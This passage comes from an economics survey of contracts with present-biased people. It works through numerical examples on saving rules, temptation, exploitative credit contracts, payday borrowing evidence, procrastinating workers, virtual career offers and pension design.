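Suppose a person has $90 to divide between spending now and saving, both bring logarithmic utility, and β = 0.8. Let q be the weight on current spending, uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1.5. In advance, the person wants to spend 90q/(q + 1), but when the time comes, they want to spend 90q/(q + 0.8). The best restriction requires them to save at least $40 and otherwise lets them choose freely.

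| Urgency q | Spending the person wants in advance | Spending without restrictions | Spending with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $30 | $35 | $35 |
| 1 | $45 | $50 | $50 |
| 1.25 | $50 | $55 | $50 |
| 1.5 | $54 | $59 | $50 |

The $50 limit binds when q is above 1, and it is exactly right for the average person it binds. It is too strict for someone with q = 1.5, but a higher limit would also let people with less urgent needs spend more. Anyone with q above 1.2 wants to spend more than even the greatest possible need would justify, so there is no reason to let their choices vary. A stronger bias calls for a stricter rule, and if β is 0.5 or less in this example, the best rule fixes saving at $45 whatever the need.

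Amador and colleagues proved that a minimum saving level is always part of the best restriction when needs vary continuously within limits. It is the whole of it if and only if

F(q) + (1 − β)q f(q)

does not fall as q rises towards the point where the rule binds. Here F(q) is the share of cases with urgency up to q, and f(q) measures how common q is. Many distributions meet this condition, especially if the bias is mild. When it fails, the best restriction is more complicated, and may involve ruling out some moderate levels of spending. When it holds, a person can put the minimum in an account that stays locked until the later date. Halac and Yared apply a similar approach to fiscal rules for a present-biased government whose needs persist over time.

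If payments are possible, people needn't give up flexibility to get commitment. Galperti (2015), in *Commitment, Flexibility, and Optimal Screening of Time Inconsistency*, shows that a provider who can observe a person's bias will offer a device that leads to the efficient choice in every circumstance. For saving, the device rewards deposits and penalises withdrawals by just enough to offset the bias. Even a monopolist offers this device, for the same reason that the gym offers its sophisticated customers an efficient contract.

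When the provider can't observe the bias, it has to leave time-consistent customers some gain to make them choose their own savings device, because they would collect more of the rewards and incur fewer of the penalties in the biased customers' device. To keep that gain small, the provider gives biased customers less flexibility than is efficient at both the top and the bottom of the range. An earlier draft, *Optimal Screening of Time Inconsistency* (Galperti, 2013), gives an example in which the efficient choices in four circumstances are to deposit 2, deposit 1, withdraw 1 and withdraw 2. The biased customer's device leads to deposits of 0.9 in the first two and withdrawals of 0.5 in the others.

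A time-consistent person makes better use of choices than a biased person does, and so values any device with real choices more. A device with only one option is worth the same to both. This is why the casino could sort sophisticated and naive visitors without losing profit, while Galperti's provider always loses some.

The casino includes unused options to attract naive customers, while Galperti's provider may add tempting unused options to the time-consistent person's device to keep away biased customers, who know they would give in. If the temptation isn't strong enough, the provider also has to distort the time-consistent person's choices.

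### Is changing taste necessary?

Eliaz and Spiegler separate the effects of changing tastes and mistaken forecasts, and find that exploitation comes from the mistaken forecasts. If tastes change but the seller agrees with each customer's θ, the best menu for all types is a single commitment contract, with no exploitation. If customers are time-consistent but misjudge the odds of having tastes v, exploitative bets can remain. A commitment contract then no longer has the same value for everyone, so the seller may exclude some customers.

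Models of temptation provide another test because they involve no conflict between selves. In Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 2001 version, a person has one stable set of preferences over menus, and resisting temptation is unpleasant. Someone who chooses a salad from a menu that includes cake enjoys it less than if the menu had no cake. This loss of enjoyment equals the temptation value of the most tempting option minus that of the chosen one.

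Customers who foresee the effort of resisting temptation will pay for a shorter menu. *Nonlinear Pricing with Self-Control Preferences* (Esteban, Miyagawa and Shum, 2004) finds that if all customers are tempted by more expensive, better products, a monopolist's best menu has only one item. Amador and colleagues find that their result on minimum saving also holds under temptation, with a similar condition. Commitment then has the added benefit of sparing people the effort of resisting. For customers who know themselves, temptation and present bias therefore lead to much the same contracts.

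For naive customers, the result depends on how self-control works. *Willpower and compromise effect* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren, 2020) assumes that resisting temptation is effortless up to the limit of a person's willpower and impossible beyond it. A customer rents a car, expecting to have no trouble resisting temptation. The figures below illustrate the model for a customer with a willpower of 25.

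| Car | Value at booking | Temptation value at the counter | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Mid-size | 50 | 60 | 53 |
| Luxury | 55 | 85 | 59 |

At booking, the customer plans to take the economy car, because the others cost more than they are worth. At the counter, the temptation values after subtracting prices are 26 for the luxury car, 7 for the mid-size car and 0 for the economy car. The gap between the luxury and economy cars is too large for the customer to resist the luxury car and take the economy one. The gap between the luxury and mid-size cars is small enough to resist, so the customer takes the mid-size car and pays 53 for a car worth 50.

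Nobody rents the luxury car, but the contract doesn't work without it. If the firm offered only the other two, it would have to price the mid-size car below 35 to make it irresistible. At the prices that are best for the firm, it can overcharge for the mid-size car by 10 if the customer's willpower is 20 or less. Above 20, the overcharge falls by one for each extra unit of willpower. It reaches zero at 30, where even a naive customer pays 50. Masatlioglu and colleagues also find that partial awareness doesn't help, because anyone who overestimates their willpower, however slightly, accepts the same contract as a completely naive customer.

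This safe region disappears if resisting always costs something. In Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren (2019), *Contract Design with Costly Convex Self-Control*, the cost rises at least in proportion to the temptation. With Gul and Pesendorfer's proportional cost, suppose each unit of temptation resisted costs the customer l. The firm can then sell the mid-size car for

50 + 10 × l/(1 + l).

The overcharge is 5 when l = 1 and still about 0.9 when l = 0.1. Naive customers always lose, because they will always pay a little to stop resisting. Masatlioglu and colleagues also find that the seller replaces the efficient product with one chosen partly for how tempting it is. If the cost rises more than in proportion to temptation, a three-option contract like the car-rental one is strictly the most profitable.

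An experiment could help separate these accounts. If the firm removed the luxury car at the counter, a customer with limited willpower would switch from the mid-size car to the economy one. In Eliaz and Spiegler's model, and in the version of temptation with a proportional cost, removing a car the customer wasn't going to choose would not affect the customer's choice.

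## Loans: what competition does and does not fix

Unlike the casino in the previous section, lenders usually have rivals. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010), in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*, showed that competition does not drive out exploitative lending when borrowers misjudge their own self-control. Competing lenders hand their profits back to borrowers, but they all offer the same harmful contract because it looks best to borrowers at signing.

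### The loan

The model has three periods. In period 0 the borrower receives an amount c and signs a contract that lists one or more repayment plans. A plan consists of a payment q in period 1 and a payment r in period 2. Repaying an amount x causes hardship k(x), and each extra dollar hurts more than the last. At signing, the borrower values the loan at

c − k(q) − k(r).

In period 1 the borrower picks the plan with the lowest k(q) + βk(r), but had expected to use β̂ instead of β. Present bias does not inflate the value of c at signing, because the loan pays for something the borrower will enjoy later, such as a house or a car. Any excessive borrowing in this model therefore comes from the wrong forecast rather than from impatience at signing.

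Lenders can raise money at zero interest, and they know β and β̂. They compete until they make no profit, so c equals what the borrower actually repays. The borrower deals with only one lender and cannot default.

Suppose k(x) = x²/200, so that the last dollar of a payment of x hurts by x/100. In the best loan, the last dollar of each payment hurts as much as a dollar borrowed helps. The borrower therefore borrows 200 and repays 100 in each of two periods, for a gain of 200 − 50 − 50 = 100. Time-consistent and sophisticated borrowers both get this loan, and the sophisticated borrower's contract contains only this repayment plan, with no way to defer.

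### A slightly wrong forecast

Suppose the borrower has β = 0.8 and β̂ = 0.81. A rival can win this borrower from the lender with the single plan by lending 200.50 on the same terms and adding an option to pay 89 in period 1 and 112.20 in period 2. At signing, the borrower expects that in period 1 the hardship will be 90.50 under the original plan and 90.59 under the option, and so expects to refuse the option. When period 1 arrives, the hardships are 90.00 and 89.96, so the borrower takes the option. The rival collects 201.20 and keeps 0.70.

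Other lenders can improve on this offer too. The contract that survives competition can be derived in three steps. Let (q̂, r̂) be the plan the borrower expects to follow and (q, r) the plan they actually follow.

1. The real plan has to be just acceptable in period 1, so k(q) + βk(r) = k(q̂) + βk(r̂).
2. Moving hardship from period 2 to period 1 in the expected plan leaves it equally attractive at signing but makes it less attractive in period 1. The lender can then collect more through the real plan. It therefore pushes r̂ all the way to zero.
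3. With r̂ = 0, the expected hardship k(q̂) equals k(q) + βk(r). Since c = q + r, the contract that looks best at signing maximises q + r − k(q) − βk(r).

At the solution, the last dollar repaid causes a hardship of 1 in period 1 and 1/β in period 2. In the example, the borrower expects to make a single payment of 150 but actually pays 100 and then 125, so the loan is 225.

The lender thus offers a loan of 225 for a repayment of 150 if the borrower pays promptly. A borrower who defers 50 of the repayment owes 125 a period later, a penalty of 75. The borrower expects a gain of 112.50 and ends up with 96.88. The prompt plan is an imaginary option, and the lender would lose 75 on anyone who used it.

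The contract can also allow smaller deferrals, as long as the borrower finds them too expensive. Here, deferring even $1 would have to cost at least $19 in period 2. Heidhues and Kőszegi saw this pattern in American credit cards, which charged no interest to customers who cleared their balance within the month but charged it on every purchase if they left even $1 unpaid. In subprime mortgages, made to people with weak credit, payments often jumped after a short time. Borrowers then refinanced and paid a large penalty for ending the old loan early.

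### Why the first trace of naivety matters

The borrower's forecast, β̂, does not appear in the solution. A borrower with β̂ = 0.81 gets the same contract as one with β̂ = 1, and each loses the same amount compared with a borrower who knows that β is 0.8. Welfare drops abruptly once β̂ exceeds β because, as with the cancellation fee, the lender can set a penalty that the borrower expects to refuse but will accept, so a tiny error about β leads to a large error about repayment.

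In this example the drop is 50(1/β − 1)², which is about 3 when β = 0.8 and 50 (half the possible gain) when β = 0.5.

As in the casino, the borrower's confidence in their self-control also matters. Heidhues and Kőszegi allow for any set of beliefs and find that the loss depends on the probability the borrower gives to having more self-control than they really do. A borrower whose beliefs are spread symmetrically around the true β gives this a probability of one half, however narrow the spread. With β = 0.8, such a borrower would repay 100 and 111 and lose about 0.6, a smaller drop but still a sudden one. Being too pessimistic causes no loss, because a borrower who thinks they will defer too much dislikes contracts that let them.

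### What competition changes

A lender that offered the loan of 200 with equal payments and explained why it was better would still lose the customer, because the borrower would expect to gain 100 from that loan and 112.50 from the rival's contract.

Market power affects only the size of the loan, just as it affected only the gym's fixed fee. The table compares competing lenders with a monopolist whose customers have no other way to borrow.

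| Market and borrower | Loan | Expected repayment | Actual repayment | Borrower's true gain | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, sophisticated | 200 | 100, then 100 | 100, then 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Competition, β̂ = 0.81 | 225 | 150, then 0 | 100, then 125 | 96.9 | 0 |
| Monopoly, sophisticated | 100 | 100, then 100 | 100, then 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Monopoly, β̂ = 0.81 | 112.5 | 150, then 0 | 100, then 125 | −15.6 | 112.5 |

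Competition increases the partially naive borrower's gain by 112.50. But the total gain shared by borrower and lender is 96.9 with or without competition, compared with 100 when the borrower is sophisticated. The difference of 3.1 is lost because the partially naive borrower borrows too much and repays too late.

A market with no long-term contracts would do better. An earlier draft of the paper (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2008) compares the long-term contract with one-period loans that the borrower renews in period 1. One-period loans don't stop the borrower from deferring too much, but they also don't let lenders set a trap. In the example, the partially naive borrower would gain about 98.8.

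### Limiting the penalty

Heidhues and Kőszegi propose banning disproportionate penalties for deferring small amounts. In the simplest version of the rule, the contract sets an amount due in period 1 and a single interest rate on whatever the borrower defers.

The sophisticated borrower loses nothing under this rule. Suppose they borrow 200, owe 180 in period 1, and pay 25 per cent interest on anything they defer. That rate exactly offsets β = 0.8, so in period 1 they pay 100 and defer 80, which grows to 100. Under the same contract, a borrower with β̂ = 0.81 would expect to pay about 100.60 and then 99.30. A small error about β now leads to only a small error about repayment, so the loss almost disappears.

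The result is guaranteed only for borrowers who are not too naive, because a very naive borrower may still expect to defer much less than they will. In this example, though, the rule works even for a completely naive borrower, who would take a loan of about 202 and gain almost exactly 100.

Heidhues and Kőszegi argue that sophisticated borrowers need a deferral rate high enough to offset their bias, not a penalty out of proportion to the amount deferred, even though a harsh penalty is also a commitment device that these borrowers will pay for. A cap on the interest rate itself would remove the 25 per cent that keeps the sophisticated borrower on schedule, so Heidhues and Kőszegi recommend one only where many borrowers are naive.

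The answer is weaker when lenders cannot observe β. Suppose half of all borrowers have β = 0.81 and know it, while the other half have β = 0.8 and believe it is 0.81. All sign the same contract, for a loan of about 202.50. The sophisticated half repay 111 and then 89, and gain 101.2. The others plan to do the same but repay 91 and then 114, and gain 96.2. Lenders lose money on the sophisticated half and recover it from the rest. Similarly, Heidhues and Kőszegi note that credit-card companies seem to roughly break even on customers who clear their balance and earn most of their profit from those who don't.

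Limiting the penalty gives everyone in this example a gain of nearly 100. Average welfare rises by about 1.3, but sophisticated borrowers lose a subsidy of 1.2. Everyone would oppose the rule when signing, because they all expect to repay on time.

American regulators have adopted similar limits. In 2008 the Federal Reserve Board restricted early-repayment penalties on high-interest mortgages. The Credit CARD Act of 2009 banned interest on the part of a balance that the cardholder had paid off within the grace period, and required late fees to be "reasonable and proportional" to the violation. Opponents argued that the rules would reduce lending. In the model's example, lending does fall, from 225 to about 200, but this is a benefit because the extra 25 was a mistake.

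### Longer contracts

Present bias can matter only when there are at least three periods, and real loans last much longer than that. Gottlieb and Zhang (2021), in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, let the contract run for any number of periods and found that the loss to naive customers shrinks towards zero as the number of periods grows.

In their model, a customer hands over their income to a firm, which pays it back as consumption over time. Consumption starts in the first period, so present bias also affects the decision to sign. One example has three months, no interest, δ = 1, β = 1/2, and a utility of √c from consuming c in a month. With a total income of 900, the best long-run plan is to consume 300 a month.

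A completely naive customer signs a contract for 400 in the first month, nothing in the second and 2,500 in the third. In the second month, the impatient customer finds 400 immediately and 100 a month later just as attractive, so a tiny extra payment makes them switch. They end up consuming 400, 400 and 100 over the three months.

With more months, the customer repeatedly expects to go without next month in return for a large sum later, then postpones the sacrifice when next month comes. They can no longer postpone it in the last month. Gottlieb and Zhang proved that, for any β̂ above β, the customer's actual consumption is therefore the same as that of a time-consistent person who discounts the last period by an extra factor of β.

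Present bias harms the customer only in the last period, so the harm matters less as the contract gets longer. In the example, it lowers the customer's utility by 3.8 per cent of the best possible level over three months, 1 per cent over a year and 0.2 per cent over five years. *Corrigendum* (Citanna, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2023) adds that if utility has an upper limit, the firm may be unable to promise a large enough future reward, in which case no equilibrium exists. The main result holds whenever an equilibrium exists.

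Sophisticated customers do not get this benefit. In the three-month example, they would use the contract to favour the self who signs it, consuming 600 in the first month and 150 in each of the others. Their long-run utility is 49.0, compared with 50 for the naive customer and 52.0 for the best plan. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, sophisticated borrowers did better than naive ones because the self who signed the contract had no immediate consumption to favour.

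The result also depends on what firms know and on whether contracts are exclusive.

- A firm that does not know β cannot safely offer the contract above. A time-consistent customer would take it, wait for the 2,500, and leave the firm 2,000 short. Firms protect themselves by giving more biased customers contracts with too little saving, and this loss does not shrink with time.
- If customers can deal with several firms at once, they can borrow elsewhere to get through the month without income and then collect the large payment. Firms can no longer offer imaginary options of this kind, but they cannot provide commitment either, and the customer ends up saving as if no contract existed. Credit cards are a common example.

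A long contract with a monopolist is efficient in the limit, but the customer ends up worse off than if they had refused it.

Gottlieb and Zhang conclude that either long exclusive contracts need no regulation to correct for present bias or, if these markets do harm borrowers in practice, the usual models omit something important. The omission could be non-exclusive contracts or firms' ignorance of β, both of which are plausible in consumer credit.

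### The right to walk away

Many laws let customers cancel long-term contracts, such as mortgages and life insurance, whenever they like. This right can only harm a time-consistent customer. Firms will not lend to someone who can leave without repaying, so they offer only contracts in which the customer pays first and collects later.

A biased customer may benefit from being unable to borrow. Suppose the naive customer in the three-month example earns 300 each month. If they can walk away from the contract, no firm will pay them 400 in the first month, so they consume 300 a month, which is the best plan. If the 900 arrives as 100, 100 and 700 instead, the right to walk away leaves them with too little to consume in the early months. Their utility is then 46.5, compared with 50 under a binding contract.

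The right to leave therefore helps when the contract is short, the bias is strong, and income arrives roughly when the customer needs it. It cannot help when the contract is long enough, because a binding contract is then almost ideal. In an earlier draft, Gottlieb and Zhang (2018) also find that capping fees never helps customers with a steady income who can already walk away. Those who want to borrow get no long-term contract anyway, and a cap only reduces saving among those who want to save. This limits the case for capping penalties to borrowers who are bound by their contracts.

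### A borrower whose patience varies

Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, question how much of this theory depends on borrowers having conflicting selves. Their borrower is time-consistent but draws a new discount factor each period and learns it only then. The borrower plans for each possible draw and carries out the plan, but may overestimate how often they will be patient. Lenders know the true odds.

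In the version closest to the earlier papers, the borrower thinks the discount factor could be high or low, but always draws the low one. Suppose the two values are 1 and 0.5, and the borrower thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of drawing 1. With the income and utility of Gottlieb and Zhang's example, the contract pays 447 in the first month. A patient borrower would consume nothing in the second month and receive about 2,264 in the third. The impatient borrower takes 362 in the second month and 91 in the third. As the probability the borrower gives to being patient approaches 1, the contract approaches the naive customer's 400, 400 and 100.

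The contracts are similar, but Chatterjee and Garrett reach the opposite verdict. Their borrower has no long-run self whose wishes could serve as the standard, so they judge consumption by the borrower's actual discount factor. With a factor of 0.5, the best plan is to consume 686, 171 and 43. By this standard the contract makes the borrower consume too late, because it suits someone more patient than the borrower. Under conditions they set out, this loss does not vanish in long contracts.

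Chatterjee and Garrett also study rational borrowers, whose beliefs are correct. Heidhues and Kőszegi had argued that lenders dealing with these borrowers would charge more for early repayment and let them change the schedule cheaply, the opposite of credit card terms. Chatterjee and Garrett find that rational borrowers with varying patience also get worse terms when they choose to consume early. In one of their examples with two discount factors, the impatient choice reduces the value of the borrower's remaining consumption by 13 per cent.

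A penalty for late repayment therefore does not prove that a lender is exploiting anyone. If beliefs are correct, a regulator who, like the lender, cannot observe patience cannot improve on the contract. The size of the penalty is more informative. When patience can take many values and beliefs are correct, a slightly less patient borrower gets only slightly worse terms, so a large penalty for a small deferral suggests that the borrower has misjudged something. However, Chatterjee and Garrett note that such penalties can also arise with correct beliefs if there are only a few levels of patience.

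### What payday borrowers know about themselves

A time-consistent borrower has no reason to pay for help in resisting a future loan, however much their patience varies. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested whether borrowers would pay for such help and whether they foresee their own behaviour.

A typical payday loan costs $15 per $100 for two weeks, and most borrowers soon take out another. Allcott and colleagues surveyed customers of a large payday lender at 41 shops in Indiana between January and March 2019, and 1,205 borrowers gave valid answers. They asked customers to estimate their chance of borrowing from any payday lender in the next eight weeks, then checked the answers against a statewide database.

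Borrowers predicted, on average, a 70 per cent chance of borrowing. In the control group, which received no reward, 74 per cent borrowed. Less experienced customers, the roughly one quarter of the sample who had taken out three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months, underestimated their chance of borrowing by 20 percentage points. The rest were right on average. Before releasing these results, the researchers asked 103 experts in payday lending or behavioural economics to predict them. On average, the experts expected borrowers to underestimate their chance of borrowing by 30 points.

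To test whether payday borrowers were aware of their present bias, Allcott and colleagues offered some of them $100 if they stayed free of payday debt for eight weeks, and measured how much certain money they would accept instead. The offer is equivalent to a certain $100 combined with a $100 rise in the price of borrowing. For example, if a time-consistent borrower who doesn't mind risk expects the offer to reduce their chance of borrowing from 70 to 50 per cent, the price rise would cost them about $60, so the offer is worth about $40. Real borrowers disliked risk, which should have lowered their valuations, but they valued the offer at 30 per cent more than this kind of calculation implies because they wanted an incentive not to borrow.

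From these answers, Allcott and colleagues estimated an average β of 0.74 to 0.83 and an average β̂ of 0.76 to 0.87. The ratio of β to β̂ was between 0.95 and 0.98 overall, and between 0.79 and 0.89 for the least experienced quarter of borrowers. Most payday borrowers therefore seem to be strongly present-biased and aware of it.

Whether such a small error matters depends on the contract. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, a ratio of 0.98 is enough to cause the full loss. Allcott and colleagues add random changes in how hard it is to repay, and welfare then falls gradually as naivety increases. In their simulations, borrowers with the estimated biases get 89 to 96 per cent of the benefit that a time-consistent borrower would when loans are capped at $500. Banning payday loans makes these borrowers worse off, while limits on repeat borrowing help in some versions of the model by speeding up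 repayment.

These findings do not show that slight naivety is harmless in other credit markets. Indiana caps payday fees and lenders there charge the maximum, so they have less room than credit-card issuers to build penalties around customers' mistakes. Borrowers who are right on average may also include many who are too optimistic and many who are too pessimistic, and only the optimists lose in Heidhues and Kőszegi's model. New borrowers are the clearest case for protection because they make the largest errors. Payday customers also get more frequent chances to learn from their errors than mortgage borrowers do.

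## Paying a worker who procrastinates

An employer usually loses when a worker puts off a job, whereas a lender can profit when a borrower puts off a payment. *Incentives for Procrastinators* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) studies a principal who wants one task done and loses money for every day of delay. The effort the task takes varies from day to day, and only the worker sees it. Waiting is sometimes worthwhile because the task may take less effort on another day, but the principal can't tell a worker who waits for that reason from one who is procrastinating.

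### Charging for delay

Suppose each day of delay costs the firm 1. With a time-consistent worker, the firm only has to deduct 1 from their pay for each day they leave the task undone. The worker then bears the whole cost of waiting, so they wait exactly when it is efficient, even if the firm doesn't know how hard the task is.

A present-biased worker gives too little weight to tomorrow's effort and to the charge, which is deducted from later pay. The firm can correct for this with a larger charge, but the right size depends on the task.

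Suppose a firm needs a task done within three days and its workers are naive, with β = 1/2 and δ = 1. Half of them have a steady task, which takes 26 units of effort on any day. The other half have an uneven task, which takes 1 unit on easy days and 13 on hard days, and three days out of four are easy. The steady task should be done on day 1, and the uneven task on the first easy day, or on day 3 if no easy day comes.

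With a charge of 1 a day, a worker with the steady task compares an effort of 26 now with half of 1 + 26, or 13.5. They wait on days 1 and 2 and do the task on day 3. Only a charge of 26 or more makes them start. But that charge also makes a worker with the uneven task work on a hard day, because the effort of 13 is less than half of 26 + 4, or 15, where 4 is the average effort the task will take tomorrow. The table adds each worker's effort to the firm's loss from delay and leaves out the charges, which only move money between the worker and the firm.

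| Charge for missing day 1, then day 2 | Steady task | Uneven task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 1 | 28 | 1.5 | 14.75 |
| 26, then 26 | 26 | 4 | 15 |
| 1, then 26 | 27 | 2 | 14.5 |
| Efficient outcome | 26 | 1.5 | 13.75 |

The best schedule has a small charge on day 1 and a large one on day 2, which amounts to a deadline at the end of day 2. By then, three quarters of the workers with the uneven task have finished, and four in five of those still waiting have the steady task, so the large charge falls mostly on procrastinators.

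O'Donoghue and Rabin showed that the best incentives for procrastinators typically punish delay more as time passes. If the principal knows how the effort is distributed, it can always get the efficient outcome. In this example, the firm would charge 26 for the steady task and 1 for the uneven one. If only the worker knows, the principal can still get the efficient outcome from time-consistent workers but often can't from procrastinators.

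Sophisticated workers with the same β would be easier to manage in this example. Suppose the firm charges 10 for missing day 1 and 20 for missing day 2. A sophisticated worker with the steady task knows that they would also put it off on day 2, so they expect waiting today to lead to charges of 30 plus the effort of 26. Half of that total is 28, which is more than the 26 for doing the task now, so they start at once. A sophisticated worker with the uneven task still waits for an easy day, and the outcome is efficient. A naive worker with the steady task expects to do it on day 2, so they compare 26 with half of 10 + 26, which is 18, and procrastinate until day 3.

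### A career that never starts

When a firm can observe effort and pay for it straight away, present bias alone causes no difficulty. *Long-Term Employment Relations When Agents Are Present Biased* (Englmaier, Fahn and Schwarz, 2017) starts from this case, with a firm that employs a worker year after year and a worker who is free to leave at any time. Suppose the efficient effort produces output worth 100 and costs the worker 50, and the worker could get 40 elsewhere. The firm pays 90 a year and keeps the remaining 10. It offers this contract to time-consistent and sophisticated workers alike.

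A firm can earn more from a naive worker by offering two contracts each year, one real and one virtual. The virtual contract starts with a hard probation year, followed by high pay for as long as the worker stays. The worker always plans to choose it next year but takes the real contract every time, so the virtual contract is an imaginary option, like the casino's unused actions.

Let S be the yearly surplus. Let r be the worker's yearly gain from the real contract, after effort and compared with what they could get elsewhere, and let v be the same for the probation year. After probation, the firm promises the worker the whole surplus. It can't credibly promise more, because it would then do better to close down. Seen from the probation year, all those later years together are worth δS/(1 − δ). The worker accepts the job if

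r + βδ[v + δS/(1 − δ)] ≥ 0,

and chooses the real contract over the virtual one today if

r + βδ[v + δS/(1 − δ)] ≥ v + βδS/(1 − δ).

The firm makes both conditions hold with equality, which gives

v = −βδS/(1 − δ) and r = −β(1 − β)δ²S/(1 − δ).

Since r is negative, the firm pays the worker less than it would have to pay a time-consistent person for the same job. The table uses β = 0.8 and δ = 0.9.

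| Contract | Yearly pay | Worker's gain over the outside option |
|---|---|---|
| For a time-consistent or sophisticated worker | 90 | 0 |
| Real contract | 77 | −13 |
| Virtual contract, probation year | 18 | −72 |
| Virtual contract, later years | 100 | 10 |

From a year away, probation looks worthwhile, because a loss of 72 leads to later gains worth 90. When the year arrives, the loss is immediate and the worker values the later gains at only 0.8 × 90 = 72, so they are indifferent and a tiny extra payment keeps them on the real contract. They still expect to start the career next year, and this expected gain of 18, worth 13 after discounting, makes up for today's low pay. The firm earns 23 a year instead of 10.

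Probation could also mean harder work, since only the difference between pay and effort matters. Englmaier and colleagues have in mind posts abroad or demanding new assignments that employees always mean to take on. A subsidy for career development wouldn't help, because the firm would respond by making probation correspondingly harder.

Workers with a moderate bias lose the most because the loss is proportional to β(1 − β). It peaks at about 20 a year at β = 0.5 and disappears as β approaches 0 or 1. A worker with β near 0 cares too little about the future to be attracted by a promised career, while one with almost no bias would go through with probation. A higher δ makes the worker worse off because it makes the promised career more valuable.

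A worker who misses the same career year after year may eventually notice, but Englmaier and colleagues argue that learning doesn't change the contract unless it is complete. Like the lenders in the credit market, the firm offers the same terms to anyone whose β̂ is above β. Once a worker knows their β exactly, the firm has to go back to paying 90.

Bargaining power only partly protects workers. A worker who can insist on half of the surplus expects to end up 5 a year above their outside option but ends up about 1.5 below it. The exploitation disappears only when the worker can claim the whole surplus.

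The firm also doesn't need to know which workers are biased. A time-consistent worker who signed the exploitative contract would complete probation and go on to the career, but would gain only about 3 over their whole working life, measured from the first year. If more than one worker in five has β = 0.8 and the rest are time-consistent, the firm does best by exploiting the biased workers fully and letting the others have this small gain.

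### Minimum pay, firing costs and age

A pay floor doesn't help the naive worker in this model. Suppose the law sets a minimum of 85 and the cost of effort rises with the square of output. The firm raises pay from 77 to 85 and demands about 8 per cent more output, which costs the worker 8 in extra effort. The worker is as badly off as before, and the firm's profit falls slightly because the extra effort is worth less than it costs. Englmaier and colleagues derive this result for limited liability, a rule that pay can't fall below zero. Under a binding floor, a naive worker works harder than a time-consistent one but still procrastinates over the career.

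The loss shrinks as retirement approaches because the firm has fewer good years left to promise. Over a 40-year career with the same figures and no minimum pay, the naive worker's pay rises even though their effort and output stay the same.

| Year | Pay | Loss compared with the outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.3 | 12.7 |
| 30 | 82.1 | 7.9 |
| 38 | 88.7 | 1.3 |
| 39 and 40 | 90 | 0 |

This broadly matches the tendency for older workers to earn more relative to what they produce. But the match is weak evidence for the theory because other models predict something similar. For example, young workers may work especially hard to convince employers of their ability.

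Laws that make dismissal costly can also hurt naive workers. Englmaier, Fahn and colleagues (2023), in *When Protection Becomes Exploitation*, study a three-period job in which the worker joins in the first period, faces an unattractive qualification period in the second and expects high pay in the third. A firm that would have to pay to dismiss the worker can credibly promise more for the third period, so it can pay less in the first. With the figures above, the worker loses 1.3 in the first period without a firing cost and 3.9 with a firing cost of 20. Pay in the later periods doesn't change.

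Some evidence on wages fits this pattern. Leonardi and Pica (2013) found that an Italian reform that raised firing costs slightly reduced wages, mostly for young people in new jobs, while the wages of established workers held steady. The usual explanation is that new workers accept lower pay in return for job security. Englmaier and colleagues object that established workers should then have won higher wages, because they had become harder to dismiss. The Italian results don't measure self-control, so they can't show that present bias was the cause.

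The theory also assumes that firms can commit to long-term contracts. Fahn and Seibel (2022), in *Present Bias in the Labor Market*, assume that firms can't, and that effort today raises the worker's chance of a future benefit. Naive workers then do better than sophisticated or time-consistent ones. The benefit gives the firm a reason to lower wages, but naive workers overestimate how much it will cut them later, so they accept only smaller cuts now. In this setting too, employment protection and minimum wages may harm naive workers, but they make sophisticated ones better off.

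### A pension that nobody claims

A government can use the same device for a better purpose. *Optimal Retirement Policies With Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Yu, 2017) models people who work for two periods and retire in the third. The government wants to redistribute from productive people to unproductive ones, but it sees only what each person produces, so a productive person can work less and pass for an unproductive one. To prevent this, the government normally has to leave productive people better off than it would like, an extra benefit that economists call an information rent.

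Suppose a productive person has β = 0.8 and δ = 1 and would gain 1 unit of utility by producing less in the first period. The government promises those who produce a lot a choice in the second period between an ordinary pension and a larger one. Compared with the ordinary pension, the larger one lowers their utility by 5 units in the second period and raises it by 6.25 in retirement.

In the first period, a naive person expects to choose the larger pension and values its advantage over the ordinary one at 0.8 × (6.25 − 5) = 1, which equals the rent. In the second period, the 5 is immediate and the delayed 6.25 is worth only 0.8 × 6.25 = 5 to them. A slight improvement to the ordinary pension is then enough to make them choose it, although they have already produced efficiently in the expectation of receiving the larger one.

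A sophisticated person foresees this and gives the promise no value. The government can instead deter productive people from holding back by tempting anyone who produces little in the first period to produce a lot in the second. By accepting, a productive person who had held back would gain 5 units of utility immediately, net of the extra work, and lose 6.25 in retirement. They would give in, and the loss as judged in the first period, 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, cancels the gain from holding back. An unproductive person would find the extra work too hard and decline.

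| | Naive productive worker | Sophisticated productive worker |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the extra option | Those who produced a lot | Those who produced little |
| The option | Less now, more in retirement | More now, less in retirement |
| What the worker expects to do | Take it | Give in to it |
| What happens | The worker turns it down | The worker produces a lot and never faces it |

Yu calls the arrangement for naive people a betting mechanism and the one for sophisticated people conditional commitment. Partially naive people respond to either, and the government can offer both without knowing how naive each person is. If utility from consumption has no upper or lower limit, the government can do as well as if it could see everyone's productivity. With limits, the promises and threats can't be large enough to guarantee this, but they still help. Yu estimates that when everyone is present-biased,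 the gain is worth 0.46 per cent of aggregate consumption, or about $62 billion for the United States.

Time-consistent people reduce the gain because they don't need help with commitment and would claim the larger pension, which limits how much the government can promise. Conditional commitment therefore generally works better than betting when some people are time-consistent. Welfare under the best policy rises with the share of people who are present-biased.

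In practice, Yu suggests making public pensions less progressive for people who start claiming later. Naive people would work more because they plan to claim late, but would then claim early and receive the more progressive benefits. For sophisticated people, the government would allow early withdrawals from retirement accounts only after a sharp rise in income, so that those who had worked at full capacity from the start could not withdraw early.

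Unlike the firm, Yu's government wants everyone to save according to their long-run preferences. But like the firm, it makes naive people a misleading promise. It takes the rent away from productive people without their noticing and gives it to others. The productive people might have rejected the offer if they had understood it.

### When the firm sees only results

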